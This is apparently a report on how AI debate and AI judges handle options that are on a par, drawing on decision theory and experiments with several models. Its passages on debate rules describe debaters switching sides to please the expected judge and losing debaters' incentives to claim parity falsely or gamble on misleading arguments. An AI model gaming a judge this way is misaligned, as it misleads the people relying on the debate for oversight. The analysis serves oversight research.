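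| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | Alaska and $1 | Bali and $1 |
| Small box | Bali | Alaska |

Hare thinks the traveller should take the large box. Both boxes offer the same chances of Alaska and Bali, and the large one adds a dollar. Hare calls the rule behind this prospectism. As Doody explains it, the traveller should take the option that has the higher expected value on every complete ranking that fits her preferences. The large box does, because the dollar comes with either trip, just as the lift came with either charity in Schoenfield's example of the forgetful donor.

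Schoenfield's principle LINK permits either box, since neither can contain the better prize. A traveller who looked inside both boxes would be free to take either, so it seems odd to require her to take the large one just because she hasn't looked.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) reply that people shouldn't always adopt the attitude they would have with full information. Suppose one gamble gives you Alaska+ on heads and Alaska on tails, and another gives you the reverse. You should be indifferent between them before you see the coin, even though you will prefer one of them once you see it.

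They also argue directly for the large box. Imagine a swapped small box, which holds Alaska on heads and Bali on tails. The large box is better than the swapped box however the coin lands. The swapped box gives the same chances as the original small box, so the traveller should be indifferent between them. The large box is therefore better than the small one.

An opponent will reject the claim that she should be indifferent between the small box and its swapped version, since their contents are on a par rather than equally good. Francis and Gustafsson therefore start from an easier case. If one prize is an apple and the other is poison, it clearly doesn't matter which side of the coin brings which. The same is true of an orange and poison. They then use four gambles, which here depend on the roll of a die.

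| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping poison with a fruit, so you should be indifferent between neighbouring gambles. By transitivity, you should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give poison on a 5 or 6, so you can ignore those rolls. The only other difference is that the apple and the orange are swapped, so you should be indifferent to that swap too, even if the two fruits are incommensurable.

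This argument is strong because it turns a disputed claim about incommensurable prizes into a claim about easy comparisons. Anyone who rejects it must give up transitivity, the rule about ignoring shared results, or the indifference in the easy cases. Bader also defends Hare's conclusion in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017).

Doody also objects that prospectism can require a person to choose an option that is sometimes worse than the alternative and never better. Three gambles from Francis and Gustafsson's reply show how this can happen. The gambles are recast here as travel plans that depend on three equally likely kinds of weather.

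| | Storm | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Alaska+ | Bali | Alaska |
| Plan 2 | Alaska | Alaska+ | Bali |
| Plan 3 | Bali | Alaska | Alaska+ |

If plan 2 comes with an extra dollar, prospectism requires the traveller to prefer it to plan 1. But plan 1 is better in a storm, when it brings the much larger discount on Alaska, and no worse in any other weather.

Without the extra dollar, however, the same reasoning leads to a cycle. Plan 1 is better than plan 2 in a storm and not worse otherwise. Plan 2 has the same advantage over plan 3 when it is cloudy, and plan 3 has it over plan 1 when it is sunny. A judge who always favours the plan that is sometimes better and never worse will therefore prefer plan 1 to plan 2, plan 2 to plan 3, and plan 3 to plan 1, although all three offer the same chances of the same trips. Doody avoids the cycle by claiming only that a person *may* choose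 such a plan. Francis and Gustafsson answer that Doody's reasons for this permission are also reasons to prefer the plan. *Hard Choices Made Harder*, by Doody, shows that no decision theory for such cases can satisfy all of a handful of plausible constraints.

### Debating risky policies

Many policies are like the two boxes. Two plans may each lead to either of two outcomes that are on a par, depending on facts nobody knows yet, with one plan costing slightly less. Alice correctly argues that the cheaper plan offers the same chances for less money. Bob replies, also correctly, that she can't name any scenario in which it turns out better.

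The format may favour Bob, because a debate narrows to one line of argument and Alice's advantage disappears when the judge looks at a single scenario. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that many judgments require combining several lines of evidence. They suggest that one debater summarise the evidence and the other be allowed to challenge the summary at any point. They expect this to work perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure whether it works in general. Here Bob disputes how the scenarios bear on the choice, not any part of Alice's summary.

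A judge who compares outcomes one at a time can also miss the reason to choose a compromise. Francis and Gustafsson describe a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. A person might not prefer the first job to either possible result of the gamble. But the gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and holidays in proportion to their amount should prefer the first job to the gamble.

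The answer therefore depends on what the judge is asked. If the judge is asked which of the two boxes will turn out to contain the better prize, the correct answer is "neither", and everyone in the dispute can accept it. If the judge is asked which box to take, the judge needs a rule for choosing under risk, and the debaters may have to argue about that rule too.

The case for the large box is stronger when the verdict will guide many people. Suppose 1,000 travellers each face a pair of boxes, with a separate coin toss for each pair. If they all take the large box, about 500 go to Alaska, about 500 go to Bali, and together they get an extra $1,000. If they all take the small box, the split is about the same, but they don't get the money. A judge who chose each traveller's box by tossing a coin would give up about $500 in total. Someone who thinks either box is permissible can reply that no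 traveller who took the small box got a worse prize than the one in the large box. But an adviser choosing one rule for all 1,000 would need a good reason to turn down the money.

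## How do AI judges rule on questions without an agreed answer?

The circular, ranking and coin-flipping judges are simplified inventions, but researchers have also studied how real AI judges rule on thousands of contested questions. The experiments described here used questions on which people disagree, rather than pairs of options known to be on a par, because there is no agreed list of such pairs. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about parity.

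### Why disagreement doesn't show parity

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) built the No-Consensus Benchmark from about 900 questions in ten datasets. Where they knew how people had answered, they generally kept a question only if no answer had more than 70 per cent of the votes. People can disagree about such questions for different reasons.

| Question | Why people may disagree |
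|---|---|
| Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? | Some of them are mistaken |
| Are there parallel universes? | Nobody knows |
| Should one give and receive gifts with both hands? | Customs differ, and the question names no country |
| Is a day at the beach more enjoyable than one in the mountains? | Tastes differ, or neither is better |

Only the last question resembles the choice between Alaska and Bali, and even there a split vote doesn't show that the two days are on a par. Half the voters may clearly prefer beaches and the other half mountains.

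Agreement doesn't rule out parity either. On Rabinowicz's analysis, everyone asked might happen to prefer Bali, and the trips would still be on a par if preferring Alaska were just as rational. A more direct test would be to ask the same person again after slightly improving one option, as Messerli and Reuter did. None of the experiments below includes this test for an AI judge.

### Answering, judging and debating

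Radharapu and colleagues tested five models in four roles, all of which allowed a neutral verdict. In the first, a model answered the question directly and could call it debatable. In the second, it compared two short answers, one for each side, and picked the better one or declared a tie. In the third, it scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral. In the fourth, two copies of the model debated for three rounds, and another copy named a winner or declared a tie.

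Averaging the published figures over the ten datasets gives these shares of neutral results, in per cent.

| Model | Direct answer | Comparing two answers | Scoring answers separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 6 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 11 | 33 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 0.3 | 38 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 0.4 | 29 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 13 | 33 | 38 |

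All five models were less neutral as debate judges than when they answered directly, though the difference was small for Llama 8B. On matters of taste, such as beaches versus mountains, they gave neutral answers 85 to 99 per cent of the time when asked directly but declared ties in 26.5 to 74.5 per cent of debates. A developer who tested a model only by asking it questions would overestimate how often it declares ties as a judge.

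However, debate did better than the plain comparison of two answers. All five models declared more ties after a debate, and the increase was large for four of them. The rebuttals may have helped the judge recognize merit in both sides, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was the reason.

The number of ties depended far more on the judge than on the debaters. Whichever model was arguing, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared ties in 8 to 11 per cent of debates, GPT-4o in 33 to 40 per cent, and Llama 8B in 62 to 65 per cent. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep to their initial stance. These figures are only weak evidence for that, because they show how often a judge declares a tie but not which side it picks when it doesn't.

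Llama 8B's apparent lead over the other judges in the table may just reflect a tendency to declare ties. On one dataset, which asks which of two events better explains how a short story ends, it gave a neutral answer 10 per cent of the time when asked directly but declared a tie in 59 per cent of debates. The benchmark has no questions with agreed answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether Llama 8B would have declared as many ties on those.

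### What a declared tie means

A tie between two arguments is different from a tie between two options. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges often declared a tie when both sides had argued well, whatever the question. A judge could therefore call a debate about Alaska and Bali a tie because both speeches were excellent, even if Bali was clearly the better trip. They also had GPT-4o compare the words "yes" and "no" without any arguments. It declared a tie on 99 per cent of the matters of taste, because neither answer gave it anything to assess.

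The answers offered to a model also affect how often it stays neutral. When the researchers stopped offering GPT-4o a neutral option, its share of neutral answers fell from 84 to 30 per cent on one set of moral dilemmas, and from 97 to 89 per cent on matters of taste. So some of the neutrality in its direct answers came from the prompt offering a neutral option.

Neutrality is not always the right response to disagreement. Radharapu and colleagues point out that countries disagree about whether drinking alcohol should be legal, but that a developer in one country may still want its model to give a definite answer.

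A judge can also be too decisive, which shows only across many verdicts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Takemoto on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to endanger. Larger models mostly preferred the same options as the majority of people, but they chose those options almost every time, while people were more divided. If a slight majority of people preferred Bali, a judge like this would choose Bali almost every time.

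### The same side, again and again

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did not let their judge declare a tie. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and recorded how four models answered them. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145. This probably removed many of the hardest choices. Some of the remaining questions are easy, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe to let a defendant go.

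The four models then debated one another on all 145 questions, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. In some debates both sides wrote their speeches at the same time, and in others they took turns. The researchers also tested a format in which a single AI adviser argued for one side and answered the judge's questions. Because the judge saw each question many times with different models arguing, the researchers could measure how often it chose the same side.

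Their measure is the share of verdicts for whichever side won more often, so it can't fall below 50 per cent. But even a judge who tossed a coin would score higher than that, because a run of tosses rarely splits exactly in half. For an even number n of verdicts, the coin-tossing judge's average score is

1/2 + C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹,

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n verdicts.

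| Format | Verdicts per question | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Coin-tossing judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 8 | 77.7% | 63.7% |
| Debate in turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61.3% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58.1% |

Claude's verdicts were clearly not random, since changing the debaters, and with them the arguments, seldom changed which side won. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, but they didn't measure those beliefs. Another explanation fits some of the questions, because a good judge should rule against the bribe every time.

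Stability therefore can't show whether a judge is right. A judge that always gives warmth a high weight will rule for Bali in every debate against Alaska, however well Alice argues, and score 100 per cent for stability. Those verdicts are all correct if Bali is better, but all wrong if the trips are on a par. If they are on a par, a judge that wavered between the two trips would also be wrong every time. The score then measures only how strongly the judge leans to one side.

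Two other results suggest that Claude did lean. The debaters won more often when they defended the answer they had originally given. Carro and colleagues take this to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But another model, GPT-5, compared single arguments without knowing who had written them or what the writer believed, and it rated those *against* the writer's original answer as clearer and more relevant. If the better-rated arguments lost more debates, something other than their quality probably affected the verdicts. For example, Claude may have shared the debaters' original opinions.

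### An advantage for the second speaker

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six model pairings. The second speaker could answer everything the first had said in that round and had the last word. If Alaska and Bali are on a par and the judge must choose, speaking order could easily decide the verdict.

The size of this advantage is hard to establish because the first speaker chose its side and the second took the other. The researchers had told the first speaker that the judge was someone likely to reject its original answer, such as a vindictive person with a taste for vigilante justice. They actually gave the judge no such character and told it to be objective, but first speakers often switched to the side they expected the described judge to favour. This left the second speaker with the first speaker's original answer,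 which may also have been the answer Claude preferred.

Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters who chose their own answers would choose true ones. In this study, though, the debaters often switched to the answer they thought the judge wanted to hear. They rarely switched when the researchers left out the description of the judge.

### Training for consistency

If stability doesn't show correctness, training a model to be stable may not make its verdicts better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, using 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then judged its own arguments in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers trained it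 to write more like the winners.

They used a logic program to check that no single action could fulfil both duties in each dilemma. This shows that the duties conflict, but it doesn't establish parity, because one duty may still outweigh the other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues give the example of a promise that someone must break to prevent serious harm.

After training, they tested the model on material it had not seen.

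| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Replies to advice-seekers that accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Quarrels in which the model sided with the narrator, whichever party was narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Fables for which the model picked the right moral out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

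After training, the model was much more consistent but no better at judging. It used "must" and "should" more often and hedged less. It also accepted the user's framing more often and did slightly worse on the fables, the only one of these tests with agreed answers. The framing figures come from the model's scoring of its own replies. A larger model's scores for the same replies showed far more accepted framing both before and after training, but they also showed an increase, of 4.3 percentage points.

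The researchers got even steadier verdicts without any training, by showing the original model four well-chosen examples. Only 2.1 per cent of its verdicts then changed with the order of the options, but it accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of replies. The examples evidently also made it readier to call a dilemma irresolvable when there was an answer, as it did so for 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas, up from 5.

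For a choice like Alaska or Bali, the fall from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent may even be a drawback. If a model picks whichever trip is listed first, swapping the order shows that it doesn't consistently favour either. Once training removes this habit, the model picks the same trip in both orders, and the user gets no sign that the choice was close.

The researchers also had the model judge 15,000 pairs of other people's arguments that human readers had already rated. It could declare a tie but did so for only 3.6 per cent of the pairs before training and 8.8 per cent after. It picked a different winner when the order changed for 29.9 per cent of pairs before training and 38.5 per cent after, so counting only declared ties would miss most of its indecision. Training therefore made the model's rulings on arguments less steady, even though it made the model's own moral verdicts steadier.

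### Changing the rules or the wording

A verdict may stay the same when the options are reordered and still depend on other features of the procedure. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2026) used the 1,000 posts that had most divided readers of a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Pairs of models discussed each post for up to four rounds and stopped once they agreed. These discussions were not AI debates in the sense used elsewhere in this report, because there was no separate judge and the models were not competing to win.

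When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on only 3.1 per cent of the posts when paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6 per cent when paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while those partners changed theirs on 28.2 and 41.2 per cent. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most likely of the three to follow another model's verdict. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time if Claude answered first, but only about 40 per cent of the time if GPT-4.1 did. In the researchers' statistical model, one earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it by about nine, but made almost no difference for Claude.

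GPT-4.1 appeared to hold to its own answers in the simultaneous discussions but to adopt other models' answers in the rest. Its agreement with Claude is therefore poor evidence that a verdict is correct, since the two might have disagreed if they had spoken in a different order.

The wording of a case can matter just as much. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from the same forum and changed how the story was told or how the verdict was requested, without changing the conflict. Four models judged each version. When the researchers repeated a question unchanged, the verdicts differed about 8 per cent of the time.

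| Change | Verdicts that differed from the original |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| An added remark, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 10.8% |
| The story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

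In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models first ruled that nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with the remark quoted in the table, and three models ruled that he was at fault. The remark could be a legitimate clue to his attitude, but a change of verdict is harder to defend when it depends on where the instructions appear.

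The verdict that nobody was at fault was among the least stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say in one passage that such edits to the story changed it 54.0 per cent of the time, and in another 30.2 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for verdicts against the other person. A no-fault verdict resembles a tie in that neither party loses, though it doesn't mean that two options are on a par. If ties in a debate change as easily, a judge that correctly declares one may change its verdict when the phrasing changes.

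Without instructions to give a verdict, the models gave no verdict on blame in 21 per cent of their replies. That fell to 0.2 per cent when they had to explain themselves and then rule, and to 2 per cent when the instructions came in a system message. Like the results of Radharapu and colleagues, this suggests that giving a model the role of judge makes it more decisive.

Models can also give inconsistent verdicts when a question has a clear answer. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites a finding by Shaw and colleagues that irrelevant emotional details can shift a model's moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. The stability of a verdict is therefore a poor guide both to whether it is correct and to whether the options are on a par.

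### Disputed claims with a correct answer

Debate can help with divisive questions if they have an answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked both sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Each judge either heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides or talked to a single adviser.

Debate improved the judges' accuracy and beat the single adviser by 4 to 10 per cent. People with mainstream beliefs gained the most, up to 15.2 per cent, when judging claims about COVID-19. Sceptics who had started out wrong also improved, by 4.7 per cent. AI judges given human-like characters were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges and 69.8 per cent for AI judges without a character.

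These judges disagreed too, as people do about beaches and mountains, but here the researchers had an answer key.

### Would newer models do better?

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, and the Llama 3.1 models from Meta. Sachdeva and van Nuenen acknowledge that newer releases, which reason at length before answering, may behave differently. Gemma-4 is more recent, but the version that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained is small. The percentages above are therefore a poor guide to how the best current models would behave.

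Some evidence suggests that unstable verdicts might persist. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four early reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found that 19.4 per cent of their verdicts still changed. The models re-examined their conclusions most often on the posts where their verdicts were least stable, so further thought seems to have reflected the difficulty of those posts more than it helped to resolve it.

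De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also compared their small judge, before its training, with a version of Gemma-4 several times larger. On pairs of arguments that human readers had rated almost equally, the small judge reversed its verdict 35.1 per cent of the time when the order changed, and the large one 16.6 per cent. When the judges picked the same winner in both orders, they matched the readers' slight preference 55.0 and 57.1 per cent of the time respectively, which is little better than chance. Across all 15,000 pairs, the large judge declared a tie just 0.4 per cent of the time, even less often than the small one.

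## Can a debate detect parity and report it?

A judge who answers "neither" when asked whether a trip to Alaska or Bali is better may think the trips equally good, too close to call, or on a par. Follow-up questions about slightly improved trips can help narrow down which, much like the questions Messerli and Reuter put to people choosing between careers. But a judge who recognises parity also needs rules that let it report parity without giving debaters an easy way to avoid losing, and someone still has to choose a trip after that verdict.

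### Improving each trip in turn

Let Alaska+ and Bali+ be the same two trips, each discounted by $150. The judge hears a separate debate about each pair and may answer "neither".

| Question | If the trips are exactly equal | If one is better but they are too close to call | If they are on a par |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska or Bali? | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Alaska+ or Alaska? | Alaska+ | Alaska+ | Alaska+ |
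| Bali+ or Bali? | Bali+ | Bali+ | Bali+ |
| Alaska+ or Bali? Bali+ or Alaska? | The discounted trip, both times | The discounted trip, at least once | Neither, both times |

Improving each trip in turn makes the test much stronger. In the earlier example, a traveller who misses differences of $100 or less still said "neither" when Alaska got the discount, because that made it only $70 better than Bali. The same discount on Bali makes it $230 better than Alaska, which she notices. A discount on Alaska alone is sure to expose a hidden ranking only if it exceeds twice her detection limit. Discounting each trip in turn exposes one whenever the discount exceeds the limit, which it must for her to tell Alaska+ from Alaska.

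This reasoning assumes that she compares all pairs equally well. Suppose she has never been to Alaska and badly misjudges it. Her mistake affects Alaska and Alaska+ alike, so it cancels out when she compares those two, but not when she compares either with Bali. Her answers could then match the last column even though one trip is better. Giving her more information and repeating the questions would help, since ordinary ignorance should shrink as she learns, but not if the ranking is impossible to discover, as some defenders of the ignorance view allow.

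The test cannot distinguish parity from vagueness. If "better" is vague, a careful judge will answer "neither" to the same questions, because neither trip is definitely better and a small discount doesn't change that. The judge would also give the same answers if the trips were roughly equal or incomparable. The judge can therefore honestly report only that neither trip is clearly better and that a $150 discount on either one makes no difference. Calling the trips "on a par" requires a further philosophical argument.

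### What if the judge must always pick?

If the judge has to name a winner every time, the test can instead count how often each trip wins. Audiffren and Ralaivola (2016), in *Decoy Bandits Dueling on a Poset*, studied a similar problem in machine learning, where an algorithm must find the best options using only the winners of pairwise comparisons. Their example is recommending films to a new user when some pairs, such as a documentary and a horror film, cannot be compared. They model a choice between incomparable films as a fair coin toss. Two comparable films of nearly the same quality also each win about half the time. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) explains that repeating the comparison therefore never shows whether two options are incomparable or nearly equal.

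Audiffren and Ralaivola solve this with *decoys*, slightly worse copies of each option. A decoy must clearly lose to the original and to anything better than the original, but remain incomparable with anything the original is incomparable with. Two films are comparable exactly when at least one clearly beats the other's decoy. This is the small-improvement test in reverse. Like that test, it needs a changed version of both options, because nobody knows in advance which is better.

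They also calculate that if each decoy loses to its original at least 60 per cent of the time, about 1,750 comparisons give the right answer with 95 per cent confidence. If it loses at least 70 per cent of the time, about 440 are enough. A worse decoy reduces the number of comparisons needed, but a decoy can be too bad. A film shown at 32 by 24 pixels is unwatchable, so it loses to films of every genre.

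The coin-toss assumption fails if an AI judge has a settled leaning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, usually ruled for the same side of a moral question whoever was arguing. A judge that leaned towards Bali would make it look better even when the trips are on a par. Decoys come from research on how to steer customers towards a product by showing them a worse version of it, so each question should go to a fresh copy of the judge that hasn't seen the other versions.

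### Why one score per trip is not enough

Developers who let judges declare ties need a statistical model that allows for them. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used one that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, and they counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the two arguments swapped places. The model extends Bradley–Terry by adding a number ν > 1 that controls how common ties are:

P(x beats y) = e^(sₓ) / (e^(sₓ) + ν e^(s_y)).

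The probability of a tie is 1 minus the sum of both sides' chances of winning. For two options with the same score, this is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), so they tie half the time when ν = 3. Setting ν to 1 removes ties and reduces the model to Bradley–Terry.

In effect, the model combines a single score for each option with a threshold. Option x wins more than half the time exactly when sₓ − s_y is greater than ln ν. Call this threshold t. Say that one trip beats another if it wins more than half the time, and that two trips tie if neither does. Writing A for Alaska and B for Bali, the pattern expected under parity requires four things:

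1. Alaska+ beats Alaska, so s(A+) − s(A) > t.
2. Bali+ beats Bali, so s(B+) − s(B) > t.
3. Alaska+ ties with Bali, so s(A+) − s(B) ≤ t.
4. Bali+ ties with Alaska, so s(B+) − s(A) ≤ t.

Adding the first two inequalities gives

s(A+) + s(B+) − s(A) − s(B) > 2t.

Adding the last two gives

s(A+) + s(B+) − s(A) − s(B) ≤ 2t.

Both cannot be true, so no choice of scores and threshold fits all four facts.

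Giving each trip a range of scores doesn't help if one trip beats another only when its whole range is higher. The bottom of Alaska+'s range would have to be above the top of Alaska's, which is at least as high as the bottom of Bali+'s. The bottom of Bali+'s range would have to be above the top of Bali's, which is at least as high as the bottom of Alaska+'s. So the bottom of Alaska+'s range would have to be higher than itself.

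Suppose a judge answers these four questions correctly every time and a developer fits the Rao–Kupper model to the results. The best fit approaches a prediction that each of the four comparisons ends in a win half the time and a tie half the time. The model would then give Alaska+ the same chance of beating Alaska as of beating Bali. Allowing ties is therefore not enough if the developer then trains debaters on a single score per trip.

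### Models with several rankings

A model with several rankings can fit the four facts, because every ranking can put Alaska+ above Alaska while the rankings disagree about Bali. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested such a model on seven AI systems with downloadable weights. The systems had to choose one item from every pair in a set of 50, with different wordings and in both orders. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person to sacrifice to a runaway car.

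If each item had a single score plus independent random noise, choices would obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. So if Alaska and Bali each win half the time and Alaska+ beats Alaska 95 per cent of the time, Alaska+ must beat Bali at least 95 per cent of the time. If Alaska and Bali are on a par, Alaska+ might beat Bali only slightly more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found that the systems broke the rule too often for noise to explain, though they did not test small improvements. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

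But several rankings also appeared in questions of fact, so they are not a sign of parity. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, third by population in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They acknowledge that their method can't tell several rankings from errors that affect related items together, such as the traveller's misjudgment of both Alaska trips.

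In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang proposes deliberately giving an AI agent several reward models that weight its objectives slightly differently. If they all rank one option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all rank the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If their rankings conflict, the agent reports a hard choice. This design passes the small-improvement test because a small discount need not make the reward models agree.

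Wang proposes the idea but has not built it. The main difficulty is deciding which weights to include, because a narrower range can turn a hard choice into an easy one. Someone has to defend the range, and they can't rely on the rankings that show up in a system's choices if some of those rankings are mistakes like the one about Denver.

### A third verdict, and what it should pay

The simplest change to the rules is to let the judge answer "neither is better, and they are not equally good". Evidence from questions with known answers suggests judges might use this answer too often. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four AI models lists of someone's stated preferences and asked which of two items that person preferred. The list didn't always determine the answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often named a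 preference when none followed from the list, while GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B often missed one that did.

Adding the option "not enough information to decide" helped Gemini recognise open questions, but it led Claude to choose that option even when there was an answer. These questions concern missing information rather than parity, and newer models may do better. Still, the result shows that adding a third answer can introduce errors as well as correct them.

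A losing debater also has an incentive to claim that the options are on a par even when they aren't. Irving and colleagues discuss the same danger with admissions of ignorance. They say debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Their rule that a debater must successfully argue for its ignorance should also apply to parity claims, but the payoffs matter too.

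Let p be a debater's chance of winning if it argues for a trip, and r the chance that the judge accepts a claim of parity. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A debater loses if the judge rejects its parity claim.

| If the judge accepts the claim | Expected score for claiming parity | Worth claiming with an even chance of winning (p = 0.5) | Worth claiming when losing (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
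| The debate is a draw | r − 1 | Never | If r is above 40% |
| The claimant wins | 2r − 1 | If r is above 50% | If r is above 20% |

If a successful claim of parity ends the debate in a draw, a debater with an even chance of winning gains nothing by truthfully reporting parity, while one that expects to lose has a reason to claim it falsely. Counting a successful claim as a win gives the honest debater a reason to report parity, but it also gives the debater that expects to lose an even stronger reason to claim it falsely.

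The rules can deal with this by requiring debaters to make any claim of parity in their opening answers, before it is clear which one is losing. The original debate experiment, which used handwritten digits, supports committing debaters early. When the liar no longer had to name a digit at the start, the honest debater's win rate fell from 88.9 to 74.4 per cent.

The rules could also require a parity claim to pass the small-improvement test. Neither debater should choose the size of the improvement, because the claimant would pick one too small to matter and the opponent would pick one so large that any parity claim would fail. Developers would have to fix the size in advance and check that the judge prefers Alaska+ to Alaska.

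Even then, false parity verdicts may outnumber true ones. Suppose one pair in ten is on a par, and the judge accepts parity for 80 per cent of those pairs and for 20 per cent of the rest. Only about 31 per cent of its parity verdicts would be right. Developers can estimate part of the error by including pairs with a known answer, such as Alaska and Alaska+. They can't do this for difficult cases, where one of two very different trips is slightly better. Irving and colleagues note the same limit. Anyone would notice if debaters admitted ignorance all the time, but people may miss other failures to strike the right balance.

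### Scores and changes of mind

Irving and colleagues also suggest letting the judge award Alice any score a from −1 to 1, with −a going to Bob, to discourage a debater that is behind from gambling. Suppose Alice is heading for −0.2, and a misleading argument would take her to 0.5 three times in ten and to −0.7 otherwise. If only winning counts, the argument raises her chance of winning from zero to 30 per cent. With graded scores, it lowers her average score to −0.34, so she should leave it out. They admit it is unclear how to ask judges for such scores.

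Scores for pairs can record the pattern expected under parity, because they don't have to be derived from a single score for each trip. A judge could give 0 for Alaska+ against Bali and 0.3 for Alaska+ against Alaska. But a 0 might also mean that the trips are equal, that the judge doesn't know which is better, or that both sides argued well. Graded scores also make evasion easier. A debater heading for −0.8 can pull the score towards 0 by making the question seem difficult, without having to defend a claim of parity.

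Another suggestion in the founding paper is to ask for the judge's opinion at several points in a debate. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, debate isn't working. If the judge is allowed to say "neither" and settles on that answer, that is some evidence of parity. A judge who keeps switching between Alaska and Bali may be facing a parity case under rules that forbid the right answer, or may just be easy to persuade. If the rules counted switching as parity, a losing debater could avoid a loss with one more striking speech. It would be safer to treat switching as a reason to run the small-improvement test.

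### Acceptable trips, defaults and lotteries

The judge could instead decide whether each trip is acceptable, meaning that no available trip is better. Alaska and Bali can then both be acceptable, and nobody has to claim parity. Wang describes a similar approach to sharing donated livers. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded deaths, differences between regions and the distance each organ travelled. They ruled out any policy that another matched or beat on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

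However, "acceptable" can become as easy a verdict to reach as "on a par". If Bob is bad at finding better trips, or the judge doubts every ranking he offers, every trip will be judged acceptable. A shortlist of every trip is obviously useless, but nobody may notice a single trip that shouldn't be on the list. Calling both Alaska and Bali acceptable also doesn't tell a traveller how they compare.

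A default rule or a lottery settles what to do after a parity verdict, but it can distort the preceding debate. If the rule is to keep the existing booking, its defender only has to establish parity. If the rule is a coin toss, a debater with a 20 per cent chance of winning can raise its trip's chance of being chosen to 50 per cent by establishing parity. Developers can avoid both problems by rewarding debaters for correct claims about parity, whichever trip the traveller takes.

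*Apples, Oranges, and AGI* replies to McCay and suggests a different default. McCay wants AI models to recognise when options are incommensurable, and proposes something like a Turing test for this ability. The reply argues that incommensurability should never affect what people do, because anyone who isn't certain of it should act on the remaining chance that one option is better. If the judge thinks it 60 per cent likely that the trips are on a par, 25 per cent that Bali is better and 15 per cent that Alaska is, the traveller should go to Bali.

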